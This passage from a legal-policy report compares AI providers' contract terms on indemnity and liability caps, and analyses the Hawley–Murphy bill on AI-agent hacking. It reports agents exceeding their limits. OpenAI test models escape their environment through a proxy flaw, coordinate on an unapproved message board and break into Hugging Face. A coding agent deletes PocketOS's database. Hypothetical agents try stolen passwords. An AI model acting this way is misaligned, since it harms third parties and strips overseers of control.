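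The shop could also have avoided all this by having the agent pass such questions to staff. Meta lets a business choose topics that the agent must hand over, and Creeta recommends doing so for refunds and complaints. The shop would then have had to pay someone to answer those questions, and it was using an agent partly to avoid that expense.

### Moltbook

Meta used similar language earlier in 2026 for a very different product. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote while their human owners watch, launched in late January. Meta agreed to buy it in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* put the closing in mid-March.

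Moltbook changed its terms within days of the acquisition. Digital Today dates Business Insider's report on the change to March 16. Before the change, the site had five short rules. Agents were responsible for what they posted, and their owners were expected to monitor and manage them, according to Shapiro's *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* (2026). Under the new terms, users are "solely responsible" for their agents and for "any actions or omissions" of those agents. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* quotes the terms as applying this to agents "whether they act autonomously or otherwise".

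The old rule probably protected users very little, because anyone harmed by a post would still have looked for a person or company to sue. It did give an owner something to cite if Moltbook tried to blame them, and the new terms take that away.

Suppose a shop owner's agent reads another agent's post asking for examples of customer complaints and replies with real names and phone numbers. Even if the owner didn't ask for this or know about it, the new terms make the owner responsible to Moltbook because the clause covers autonomous acts. The quoted words do not include a promise to pay Moltbook's legal costs, so they are closer to the suspended AI Features clause than to the Business Agent indemnity.

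Moltbook's clause is also easier to defend because its users bring their own agents. They choose the software, write the instructions and decide what information the agents can access, while Moltbook provides the place where the agents meet. The shop could have kept the customer list away from its Moltbook agent. With a Business Agent, the shop accepts responsibility for errors in a model that only Meta can fix.

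### Before the Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley and Murphy announced their bill on October 1, 2026. By then, Meta's general indemnity had been in its Commercial Terms for two and a half years, the Moltbook clause had been in place for more than six months, and businesses had been accepting the Business AI Terms since at least August. So the bill can't have prompted the general indemnity or the Moltbook clause, and it almost certainly didn't prompt the Business Agent indemnity. Meta may still have been worried about AI lawsuits in general, which companies had reason to expect without new legislation.

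The Business AI Terms also support Dickinson Wright's warning better than the draft the firm appears to quote, because they are in force, deal specifically with agents, and require the customer to pay Meta's costs. If Congress passed the bill and someone sued Meta over a break-in by a shop's Business Agent, Meta could ask the shop to cover the civil claim under its existing terms.

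## Business contracts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Dickinson Wright's summary referred to "major tech providers" rewriting their contracts. If that is right, big AI suppliers other than Meta should have made similar changes to their business terms. OpenAI did so in May 2025, when it widened the indemnity its business customers give, and again in September 2026, when it added a section that makes customers responsible for what OpenAI's agents do. Anthropic has not changed its main business contract since June 2025, though a usage policy that took effect in November 2026 sets conditions customers must meet. Much of the wording that costs customers the most, such as the limit on what they can recover, predates these changes and is common in software contracts.

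### The terms side by side

Each company spreads its terms over several documents. OpenAI's main contract with businesses is the Services Agreement, which took effect on May 31, 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on the company's developer forum. The OpenAI clauses compared here come from the May 2025 edition, but an updated edition has applied since January 1, 2026. Excerpts in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* show that the updated edition still excludes indirect damages, and the site's automated summary gives the same liability cap as before. OpenAI may have changed other clauses, so a business signing now should check the customer's indemnity in particular. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, add rules for individual products and prevail over the agreement if they conflict.

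Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from June 17, 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to them by October 21, 2026. Google's main cloud agreement contains the general rules on liability, and its Service Specific Terms add the rules for AI. The Google Cloud column below uses those terms as they stood on July 28, 2026.

Microsoft has promised since 2023 to defend its business customers against copyright claims over what its Copilot assistants produce. That promise doesn't determine who is responsible for what a Microsoft agent does, so it isn't evidence for or against the law firm's claim.

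| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for an agent's actions | The customer, who is "responsible for actions they take" | The customer, who is "responsible for all activity under its account" | Agents act "on behalf of Customer", who is "solely responsible" for how it uses safety filters |
| What the provider warrants | The service will match its documentation, but output may be inaccurate | Nothing about performance; the service comes "as is" | No promise of accurate output, or that the service will meet the customer's legal obligations |
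| What the provider indemnifies | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims over training data and over unmodified output from paid services |
| What the customer indemnifies | Claims related to its content, to applications it builds, or to use that breaks the agreement | Claims related to its inputs, or to use that breaks the usage policy and certain other rules | Claims over its use of the services, under the main agreement |
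| Liability cap | Twelve months' payments, except for indemnities, gross negligence and willful misconduct | Twelve months' fees, except for indemnities | Set in the main agreement and based on fees |

### When an outsider sues

All three providers promise to cover intellectual-property claims, meaning claims that the AI or its output copied a protected work or invention. Anthropic began offering this to customers of its programming interface on January 1, 2024, according to an announcement quoted in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*. The promise is valuable to a publisher or a software company, but it doesn't cover a shop whose agent misquotes a refund policy or a company whose agent breaks into someone else's server. A manager told that "the provider indemnifies us" could easily assume it covers those harms too.

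Even the copyright promise has conditions. OpenAI and Google withdraw it if the customer turns off the provider's safety or citation tools, and all three exclude output the customer has modified. If a shop retouches the background of an AI-generated picture of a boot and a photographer then sues the shop over the picture, the provider has a reason to refuse to pay.

The contracts differ more in what the customer promises. In the refund example, Meta spent $40,000 on lawyers and billed the shop for them. In a comparable case, the shop would have built the agent itself on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the same customers would have sued the model's provider.

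Under OpenAI's contract, the shop would probably pay. Its agent is a "Customer Application", and the shop must defend OpenAI against any outside claim related to such an application. The shop must also cover claims related to "Customer Content", which OpenAI's earlier terms defined as everything the customer puts into the model and everything that comes out. That definition includes the wrong answer about refunds.

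The shop has a much better argument under Anthropic's contract. The shop must indemnify Anthropic if the claim relates to its inputs, meaning the material it gave the model, or if it broke certain rules. Anthropic could argue that the return policy was an input. The shop could reply that the policy was correct and that the customers are suing because the model misread it. The contract doesn't require the shop to indemnify Anthropic for output alone, so Anthropic could well have to pay the $40,000 itself.

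Anthropic's indemnity also has an exception that OpenAI's lacks. The customer doesn't have to pay to the extent that the outsider's allegation arises from Anthropic's own fraud, willful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the contract. If a statute made developers directly liable for what their agents do, a customer could argue that the indemnity didn't cover a claim under that statute, because the claim arose from Anthropic's own violation of law.

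Neither company's liability cap applies to indemnities. A shop that pays OpenAI $500 a month could recover at most $6,000 from it for most failures, but could owe OpenAI $40,000, or $4 million, for a third party's claim. The cap applies to both parties, but it protects the provider far more, because the customer's largest liability is likely to be an indemnity, which the cap doesn't cover.

### When the business itself loses money

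If a furniture retailer's AI purchasing agent orders 500 sofas in the wrong color, the retailer might have to sell them at a loss of $150,000. No outsider would have a claim, so the indemnities wouldn't apply. If the retailer pays its provider $2,000 a month, the most it could normally recover under OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms is $24,000, its last twelve months of payments.

The retailer would also need grounds for a claim. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation stated that the agent asks for approval before any order above $10,000, and the agent placed this order without approval, the retailer could argue that OpenAI had broken this warranty. If the agent misread a color code, that argument would fail, because OpenAI doesn't promise accuracy. Anthropic gives no performance warranty, so a customer would need a claim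 outside the contract, such as negligence, and the cap covers that too.

OpenAI's cap has an exception for gross negligence and Anthropic's does not, a difference that could be worth a lot of money. Mayer Brown expected the company whose agent bought a thousand chairs to argue that the provider was grossly negligent. An OpenAI customer who proved this could recover its full direct losses, while an Anthropic customer would have to persuade a court or arbitrator that the law overrides the contract. Gross negligence is hard to prove, however, and few customers would have evidence of how the provider had tested its model.

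Anthropic also lists lost data among the losses it won't pay for, while OpenAI's list mentions lost profits but not data. A company whose agent wiped a database could therefore argue, under OpenAI's terms, that the cost of restoring it was a direct loss. Under Anthropic's terms, the company would first have to show that the exclusion of lost data doesn't apply. It might argue that the exclusion covers only indirect losses, since "data" appears in a list of examples of indirect damage.

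The contracts give customers much less protection for products still in testing, and providers often release agent features as previews first. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for them to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. Google's limit is $25,000, or the cap in the main agreement if that is lower. None of the three offers its usual indemnity for a preview. If the furniture retailer's purchasing agent had been an Anthropic beta, the retailer could have recovered at most $1,000 instead of $24,000.

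A business may have no contract with the company that built the model. PocketOS, for example, had bought its agent from Cursor, not from Anthropic. Similarly, if a customer picks an agent on Google's platform that comes with its own terms, Google disclaims all liability for it. The customer can then rely only on what the agent's maker has promised, which may be very little if the maker is a small software company.

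### What changed after January 2025

**OpenAI.** In January 2025, OpenAI's business customers were under the older contract, the *Business terms*, one edition of which dates from November 2023. It already made customers "responsible for all activities that occur under your account" and "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". It also capped liability at twelve months' payments and supplied the service "as is", apart from the promise about documentation. These clauses were not a reaction to AI agents.

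OpenAI's old terms required customers to indemnify it for claims related to their "Input". In an important change, the Services Agreement of May 2025 replaced that word with "Customer Content", which seems to add the model's output. This probably made little difference to companies that had built their own applications, since the old indemnity already covered those applications. It matters more to a company that uses OpenAI's products directly. If an employee asks ChatGPT for a market report and a competitor sues OpenAI over a false statement in it, the company is now much more likely to have to pay.

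Customers also gained a commitment from OpenAI not to materially reduce its copyright indemnity for output during a contract without the customer's written consent. OpenAI can still exclude new features. In October 2026 it added a tool that creates synthetic voices from text prompts and excluded the tool from the indemnity, as ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms* records.

According to ConductAtlas (2026), OpenAI added the section on agents on September 30, 2026, one day before Hawley and Murphy announced their bill. There is no sign that OpenAI was responding to an earlier draft of the bill. The section covers "dots", OpenAI's name for its autonomous agents, and related features. It makes the customer responsible for the agents' actions, the content they share and the purchases they make. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the customer is supposed to take the error to its bank or payment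 provider.

The amount of legal risk the section moved is less clear. OpenAI could already have argued that whatever an agent did was activity under the customer's account. By July 2026 its terms also made customers "solely responsible" for actions they took through connected apps, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026). But a customer could have replied that these clauses covered what people do with the software, and that none of its staff had told the agent to do what it did. The new section removes most of that argument.

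It also requires customers to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. A property manager might let an agent email tenants overnight without anyone reading the messages. If the agent sent one tenant's bank details to forty others and the tenant sued OpenAI, OpenAI could argue that the manager had breached the agreement, which is one of the grounds on which a customer must indemnify OpenAI. The manager would answer that reading every email defeats the purpose of having an agent. Either side could win, because the section doesn't define "appropriate".

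**Anthropic.** The financial limits in Anthropic's contract have hardly changed since its *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), which took effect on May 1 of that year and contain the same twelve-month cap, list of excluded losses and "as is" clause. The 2024 terms only required customers to report a compromised account, while the current contract makes them responsible for all activity under their accounts.

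Anthropic also became stricter about its customers' own users. In 2024 a business had to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure its users followed the usage policy. Under the current terms, the business and its users may use the service only in compliance with that policy. Anthropic also widened its own indemnity from four named types of intellectual property to any type. All these changes came between May 2024 and June 2025, so some may date from before January 2025.

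**Google.** Google's terms now define AI agents as systems that act on the customer's behalf in a "supervised or autonomous manner". It isn't clear when Google added this definition. It would help Google argue that an agent belongs to the customer who started it, but it doesn't by itself make the customer pay for anything. Google's AI clauses also moved up by one number in February 2026, which had no effect on liability.

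Some smaller suppliers have also changed their terms. Vercel's *Updates to legal terms*, a web hosting company's notice that someone reposted on a forum, says the company rewrote its terms to clarify who is responsible when AI acts on a customer's account, including AI tools the customer connected itself. Linear's *Terms of Service Changes* (2026), from a project-tracking software company, describes a more balanced revision, in which Linear added an indemnity for intellectual-property claims and took one from its customers in return. Linear also extended its liability caps, which had protected only Linear, to cover customers.

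Dickinson Wright was right that Meta was not alone. OpenAI's wider indemnity and its agent-specific section both move risk to customers. But the caps, the "as is" clauses and the exclusion of indirect losses were in place before 2025, and sellers of ordinary business software use them too. A handful of companies is too few to show a trend across the industry, especially when some of their changes favored customers. The broadest wording, "any and all risks", was in the Meta draft that never took effect.

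### How a usage policy can shift risk

A provider can also change who pays by adding rules to its usage policy, without editing the contract's liability clauses. Anthropic's contract requires customers to follow its usage policy, a separate document on what they may do with its models. If a customer breaks the policy and an outsider sues Anthropic over that use, the customer has to cover the claim.

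Anthropic announced a new version on October 8, 2026, and it took effect on November 12. Most news coverage was about its ban on sustained, pointless cruelty toward the company's AI, Claude. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), by the intellectual property law firm Marks & Clerk, argues that other parts matter more to businesses. Where Claude may influence someone's health, legal rights, finances, livelihood or access to essential services, a qualified person must oversee its use, and the business must disclose that AI was involved.

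Suppose a staffing agency uses Claude to reject job applicants automatically, and a rejected applicant sues both the agency and Anthropic, claiming that the system discriminated against her. If the agency complied with the policy, Anthropic would have to argue that the claim is related to the agency's inputs, perhaps because the agency supplied her résumé. If nobody qualified was overseeing the rejections, Anthropic could argue more simply that the agency broke the policy, that the claim is related to that use, and that the agency must therefore pay for Anthropic's defense and any judgment. The liability cap wouldn't apply, because this is an indemnity.

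The policy has a similar effect when businesses use Claude with machines. A business that connects Claude to hardware that could injure someone must follow Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard and put appropriate safeguards in place, Marks & Clerk reports. In a warehouse with robots, an obvious safeguard would be a trained operator who can stop them. If a robot hurt a visitor while the only trained operator was at lunch, the business could face a claim from the visitor and then one from Anthropic.

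The customer can also lose its copyright indemnity, which covers only use that complies with Anthropic's terms. Anthropic can suspend a customer that violates the policy, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. For a company that runs its whole help desk on Claude, a week without service might cost more than most lawsuits.

A company's users can also put it in breach. Marks & Clerk points out that the policy covers how Claude is used, whoever is using it, so a business with a public chatbot could be in breach because of what strangers type into it. The firm advises businesses to check that their own terms of use prohibit the same conduct. Such terms would give a business grounds to remove an offender, though it would rarely recover much money from an anonymous visitor.

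Having a person check a decision to reject a job applicant or refuse a loan is one of the better ways to prevent harm, and many businesses would skip it if it weren't required. But customers had only five weeks between the policy's announcement and its start date. A company whose lawyers reviewed the main contract in 2025 and never looked at the policy again might not know its obligations had changed.

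### Who is better placed to prevent the harm

Providers have a strong case for leaving much of the risk with customers. The customer decides what the agent is for, which accounts it can enter, how much it can spend and whether anyone checks its work. OpenAI's section on agents states that customers decide what "access, authority, and instructions" to give their agents, and makes customers responsible for what the agents do. The provider usually can't tell how much is at stake. The same model, at the same price, might write a birthday message for one customer and approve a $200,000 payment for another.

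If the provider had to pay for every loss, customers would have less reason to be careful. A retailer that knew OpenAI would reimburse any bad order might give its agent an unlimited budget and stop checking what it bought. The retailer can easily avoid the worst outcomes by setting a spending limit of, say, $5,000. OpenAI can't sensibly choose that limit for its customers, because one that suits a furniture shop would be useless to an airline.

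The limits on liability also affect the price. Anthropic's contract calls them "an essential basis of the bargain", meaning that the parties agreed to the deal, including the price, on the understanding that the limits would apply. Meta estimated the price of a long customer conversation at 40 to 50 cents. If one such conversation in 10,000 led to a $5,000 loss, covering those losses would add an average of 50 cents per conversation, roughly doubling the price. A shop that never risks more than a $90 refund would then be helping to pay for losses at businesses that let their agents handle much larger sums.

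The reply is that customers control the agent's surroundings but not the model. The provider chooses how to train it, which tests to run and when it is safe enough to sell. The provider also sees failures across all its customers, while each customer sees only its own. If a model tends to misread return policies, the provider could fix the problem for every shop with one correction. Otherwise, thousands of shops would discover the flaw separately, most of them after it had cost them money.

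The contracts make this imbalance worse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit customers from reverse engineering their models, and Google's ban includes using prompts to discover the training data. The providers have legitimate reasons, since competitors could otherwise copy their work. But a customer that must judge whether an agent is safe can rely only on ordinary testing and what the provider publishes. OpenAI may also update its services periodically, so an agent that passed a customer's tests might later behave differently. OpenAI only has to notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do.

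Each side is right about different failures. The customer is better placed to prevent losses from careless permissions, vague instructions or a lack of review, while the provider is better placed to prevent a model from misreading a clear policy or ignoring an explicit limit. Many incidents involve both kinds of failure. PocketOS, for example, could have kept its access token out of the agent's reach, and better training or a confirmation step might have stopped the agent from using the token to delete the data.

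A fair contract would divide losses along these lines. Anthropic's indemnity comes closest because it depends mostly on what the customer supplied or which rules the customer broke. OpenAI's is further away because a customer that gave clear instructions and reviewed the agent's work could still have to pay if the claim was related to the model's output.

The argument about price also supports liability caps much better than it supports indemnities. A provider that charges 50 cents for a conversation has good reason to refuse unlimited liability for it. But the shop pays that 50 cents and is usually much smaller than the provider, so it has even less reason to accept unlimited liability for the provider's losses. Providers can't investigate what each customer does with the model, and they might say they need the indemnity for that reason. But Anthropic, which is in the same position, sells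 its models to businesses without a general indemnity for what the models produce.

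## The Hawley–Murphy bill's rules for operators and developers

An indemnity only shifts liability that the law already places on someone. The Hawley–Murphy bill would add liability when an AI agent breaks into a computer. Operators would be liable for running agents recklessly, and developers for leaving out reasonable safeguards. Press accounts of the bill mention no rule about contracts, so a provider that lost a civil case under it might still be able to make its customer pay through an indemnity.

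### Announced, but apparently not introduced

Hawley and Murphy announced their bill on October 1, 2026, but reporters disagreed about whether they had formally introduced it, which is when a Senate bill gets its number. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they "have introduced" the bill. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that they had announced it, and Murphy's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, used the same word. A day later, LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, still described "plans" to introduce it.

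None of the four gives a bill number for the Hawley–Murphy bill. Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, which he introduced in July, is S. 5051, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Hawley and Murphy had probably only announced their bill, and they had little time to take it further because Congress was out of session from mid-October until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. In early December the bill is still a proposal. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and the sponsors would have to start again in the new Congress. The wording could easily change before then, and what the public knows of it comes mostly from the sponsors' descriptions and press reports.

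### The CFAA's demand for intent

The CFAA's requirement of intentional access is easier to apply to human hackers than to AI agents. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organization's systems would clearly be committing a crime. The firm finds the statute harder to apply to agents, because an agent may have no malicious aim and may pursue its assigned goal by methods that nobody authorized.

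The statute already uses recklessness in one place. Another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2026), points to a provision covering anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". A hacker who breaks in on purpose can therefore be liable for reckless damage, even if the damage was unintended. But the break-in must be intentional. If a travel agency's AI booking agent guesses its way into an airline's server, the agency may have been reckless about the damage, but it did not intend the access.

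Ballard Spahr thinks a prosecutor or a victim could try to use this provision against a company that ran a highly capable model. In August 2026 the law firm noted that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

### The operator test

According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply parts of the CFAA to operators that knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". This looks a lot like the CFAA's existing provision on reckless damage. The main difference is that the operator would have to run the agent knowingly but would not have to intend any access to the victim's computer.

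If "knowingly" requires only that a business be aware it is running an agent, nearly every business customer would meet this part of the test. A travel agency that has turned on a booking agent, for example, knows that it is running one. Hawley seems to have had more in mind for criminal cases. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he proposed in a Washington Post op-ed that users be criminally liable if they knowingly deploy an agent and allow it to commit crimes. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the criminal part more narrowly, as covering users who "deploy an AI agent to commit crimes". A business that noticed a break-in and let the agent carry on would be guilty under the first description, but perhaps not under the second.

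A person is reckless if they know about a serious risk and take it anyway without a good reason. The Model Penal Code, on which many states have based their criminal law, calls this consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". A manager who never considered that an agent might hack something is negligent rather than reckless, and negligence is a lesser fault.

The reported wording is also ambiguous. Read literally, it requires the agent to be reckless, but the legal definition of recklessness is about people. A court could ask whether the operator was reckless in deploying the agent, or whether the agent's conduct would have been reckless if a person had done it. The second reading would make even a careful operator liable for an agent that behaved badly. The first is much more likely, because Hawley wrote that the bill would make users liable "when they deploy the agents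 in a reckless way".

### Three businesses under the operator test

Three hypothetical distributors of car parts each use an agent to collect suppliers' prices. In each case, the agent finds a password online, uses it to enter a supplier's server and corrupts the order records. The supplier spends $80,000 on repairs.

In March, the first distributor's IT manager reported that the agent had been trying stolen passwords on another supplier's site, but the owner kept it running because the prices were useful. The break-in came in April. The distributor knowingly ran the agent and took a risk it knew about, so it would very probably owe the $80,000 and might face prosecution. Under the current CFAA, it could at least argue that it never intended to enter this supplier's server. A prosecutor would reply that leaving the agent on after the March report came close to intending the next break-in.

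The second distributor restricted its agent to the public pages of ten suppliers, gave it no passwords and set up an alert for any attempt to log in. After the provider updated the model, the agent got around the restriction, and the distributor switched it off within an hour of the alert. This distributor also ran its agent knowingly, but it took the risk seriously, so it should not be liable.

The supplier might argue that someone should have been watching the agent constantly. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that agents often do too much, too fast, for people to supervise in detail. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that companies instead rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If it were reckless to run an agent without constant human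 review, almost every business that uses one would be reckless.

The third distributor's owner had banned agents, but a salesperson ran one without the owner's knowledge to get the prices faster. Still, US courts often attribute an employee's acts and knowledge to the employer if the employee was doing their job and meant to benefit the company. Federal courts have done this in criminal cases even where the company had forbidden the conduct. The ban would help the distributor but might not be enough.

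The supplier would still have to show recklessness. If the salesperson had no idea that the agent might try passwords, nobody at the distributor consciously took that risk. If the salesperson had seen it happen before, the distributor could be in nearly as much trouble as the first distributor. The distributor would have a much better defense if the salesperson had been running the agent for a private side business.

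### The developer test

A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, what its agent could do and failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking. A company has reason to know something if a reasonable person would infer it from information the company has, even if nobody at the company did. For example, if a developer's test results show that a model broke into 40 of 50 practice servers, the developer couldn't avoid liability by proving that no executive read them.

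Large developers would rarely win on this point, because they test their models for hacking ability. The dispute would usually be over whether their safeguards were reasonable. A developer might point to limits on which networks the agent can reach, training to refuse hacking tasks, and monitoring that stops suspicious sessions. The victim would look for a precaution that other developers took and this one didn't. This standard is close to ordinary negligence, and is easier to prove than the recklessness that the bill requires victims to show when they sue operators.

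"Reason to know" would also be an unusually low bar for a crime, since criminal law normally requires some awareness of the risk. The proposal in Hawley's op-ed was more cautious. MeriTalk summarizes it as letting prosecutors charge companies that *know* their agents are capable of criminal conduct and fail to create reasonable safeguards. According to the later report, the bill applies "reason to know" to both criminal and civil liability. The choice of standard in the final text matters a great deal for executives who could face prison.

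A business customer might also count as a developer. If a parts distributor builds its own price-collecting agent on a model from OpenAI, it has arguably developed an agent, even though it had no part in training the model. It would then have to meet the stricter test while knowing far less about the model than OpenAI does. Such a business should first check how the bill defines "developer".

The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to stop operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offense. For a distributor that takes all its orders through an agent, a court order to turn the agent off could cost more than the $80,000.

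These rules apply only to hacking, so contract and consumer law would still govern cases where an agent misquotes a return policy or wrongly orders a sofa. Most businesses are much more likely to face such mistakes than hacking.

The case of PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted the company's database, is harder. The company could argue that nobody had authorized the agent to use the access token it found, and that the agent's developers should have prevented it from doing so. The developers could answer that the agent was working inside their customer's systems, with a token the customer had left where the agent could find it. A court might agree with either, depending on how the bill defines hacking.

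### The Hugging Face break-in and the lawsuits against OpenAI

The bill fits the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face best. OpenAI was testing its models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, with fewer restrictions than its products normally have, according to Virtualization Review (2026). The models got out of the test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal package proxy, a server that fetches software from outside. Hugging Face said they reached some of its internal datasets and several service credentials, but it found no evidence that they had altered its public models or software.

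According to Davis Wright Tremaine, METR's investigation found that more than 1,200 agents had used a message board that OpenAI had not approved. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents carried out the attack.

Under the current CFAA, OpenAI can say that it never intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. The bill would make that defense much less useful. As an operator, OpenAI knew it was running the agents, so the dispute would be about recklessness. Hawley has already called both the test and OpenAI's reported failure to act after discovering the incident "reckless", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI could respond that it believed the environment was isolated. As a developer, it could hardly deny having reason to know about the hacking abilities it was testing, so it would have to show that its safeguards were reasonable.

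Because OpenAI was running its own agents, it had no business customer to bill under an indemnity.

Plaintiffs have also sued OpenAI. One is the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. Dickinson Wright reports that Florida's attorney general has sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. California followed on November 16 with a suit over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times. The three suits show that plaintiffs will pursue a developer that has plenty of money and a public record of incidents. They give little evidence of whom a victim would sue if a parts distributor had been running the agent, because the victim could then sue both the distributor and the developer.

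### Could a provider pass the cost to its customer?

MeriTalk's account of the bill covers the two tests and the powers of the attorneys general, but it mentions no rule on indemnities, waivers or liability caps. A short news report could easily omit such a rule, so it is uncertain how the bill treats these contract terms.

If the bill does not address indemnities, those in existing contracts would apply, subject to the limits that courts and state laws place on them. The provider could not pass on a conviction or a court order to stop running an agent, but it could use an indemnity to pass on the cost of civil damages.

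This matters most to the careful second distributor. The supplier can't recover from that distributor under the operator test, so it sues the provider for failing to build reasonable safeguards and wins $80,000. If the distributor had built its agent under terms like OpenAI's, it would have promised to cover claims related to its application. The provider could then ask the distributor for the $80,000 plus legal costs, and the distributor would end up paying for a break-in for which it wasn't liable under the bill.

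The distributor could rely on the exception in Anthropic's terms for Anthropic's own violations of law, because a developer that failed the bill's test would arguably have broken the law.

A liability cap would limit what the first distributor could recover from the provider after paying the supplier. It would not limit the supplier's own recovery, since the supplier never signed the contract.

Hawley has backed legislation on such clauses before. The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), which he and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over AI systems as they can over other products. One part of it is headed "Unconscionable liability limitations". Lawyers call a contract term unconscionable when it is too unfair for a court to enforce. If Hawley and Murphy want developers to bear the cost of their own failures, they could add a sentence to the new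 bill voiding any indemnity for a developer's liability under that bill.

### The case for liability

Hawley argues that companies will be more careful if they have to pay for the damage. Consider a developer that could spend $2 million a year on better isolation for its agents, which would cut the yearly chance of a $100 million break-in from 5% to 1%. The spending would prevent an average of $4 million of damage a year, so it is worthwhile. But the developer saves $2 million a year by doing nothing if the victims bear all the damage, whereas it saves money by improving the isolation if it has to pay for the damage itself.

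Murphy puts more weight on criminal penalties, and says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". The threat of prison would probably deter them more than damages, which a very rich company might treat as a cost of doing business.

An indemnity would undo part of this. If customers reimbursed the developer for the whole $100 million, its only financial reasons to spend the $2 million would again be its reputation and the risk of losing customers. In practice, a small customer could pay only a fraction, so the developer would still bear most of a very large loss. The incentive would be weakest for losses of a few thousand or a few hundred thousand dollars, which a customer can pay.

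The White House has preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound, as Krishnan reports. A hacked supplier could not use these commitments to recover its $80,000.

### Objections to the bill

Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, saying it could slow American technology, and other Republicans worry about China in particular. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) argues that heavy liability at this stage would have a chilling effect. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, similarly said that Hawley's earlier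 bills would set back American AI and the economy.

The bill's reported terms weaken this objection, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing for a break-in. Breaking into American companies also does not help the United States compete with China. But "reasonable" is vague, and a developer that can't predict which safeguards a jury will accept might hold back useful models, including those that find security flaws so people can fix them. Congress could reduce the problem by listing safeguards that count as reasonable, though the list would soon be out of date.

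RedState also objects on principle that the person who commits a crime should answer for it, and compares the bill to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison fits RedState's own example, a Chinese hacking group that impersonated Trump administration officials, because people chose the crime and the targets. It is a poor fit for the Hugging Face case, where no outside criminal told the agents to attack. That case was more like a car driving itself through a shop window during a factory test, and most people would expect the carmaker to pay for the damage.

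OpenAI has taken no clear side. A spokesperson told Roll Call that the company wanted to work with Hawley on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", which could mean testing rules rather than liability. Hawley complains that AI executives ask for regulation but also want to write the rules and get an exemption from antitrust law.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that existing law could already do some of what the bill proposes. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices, and people can sue for negligence and similar wrongs in state courts, whose rules have adapted to new technology for centuries. On this view, a new statute is less urgent than the sponsors suggest. But Ohm warned that hacking law could fall short because it requires proof of intent, a gap the bill is meant to close.

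Some of Ohm's own proposals go further than the bill. According to LaCasse, they include strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious injury or death, which means a company pays however careful it was. If the second distributor's agent had crashed a hospital's system and a patient had died, the distributor would have been liable under such a rule despite its ten-site limit and its alert. Business customers therefore have reason to prefer the Hawley–Murphy bill to some of the alternatives.

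Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, another alternative already circulating in the House, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A provider facing more of those suits would have the same reason to seek reimbursement from its customers.

Democrats won both chambers in November, which may help a bill with a Democratic co-sponsor. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for laws on AI safety and cybersecurity, but says divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They would need four Republican senators, including Hawley, to reach the 60 votes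 that can end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him with every member voting would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

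## Court rulings and statutes that limit what a contract can shift

Existing law limits what a provider can achieve by contract, whether or not Congress passes the Hawley–Murphy bill. Lawyers who write about AI agents often cite two rulings, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a customer took action against the business that had put a chatbot on its website, and *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant sued the company that sold hiring software to employers.

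### Air Canada and its chatbot

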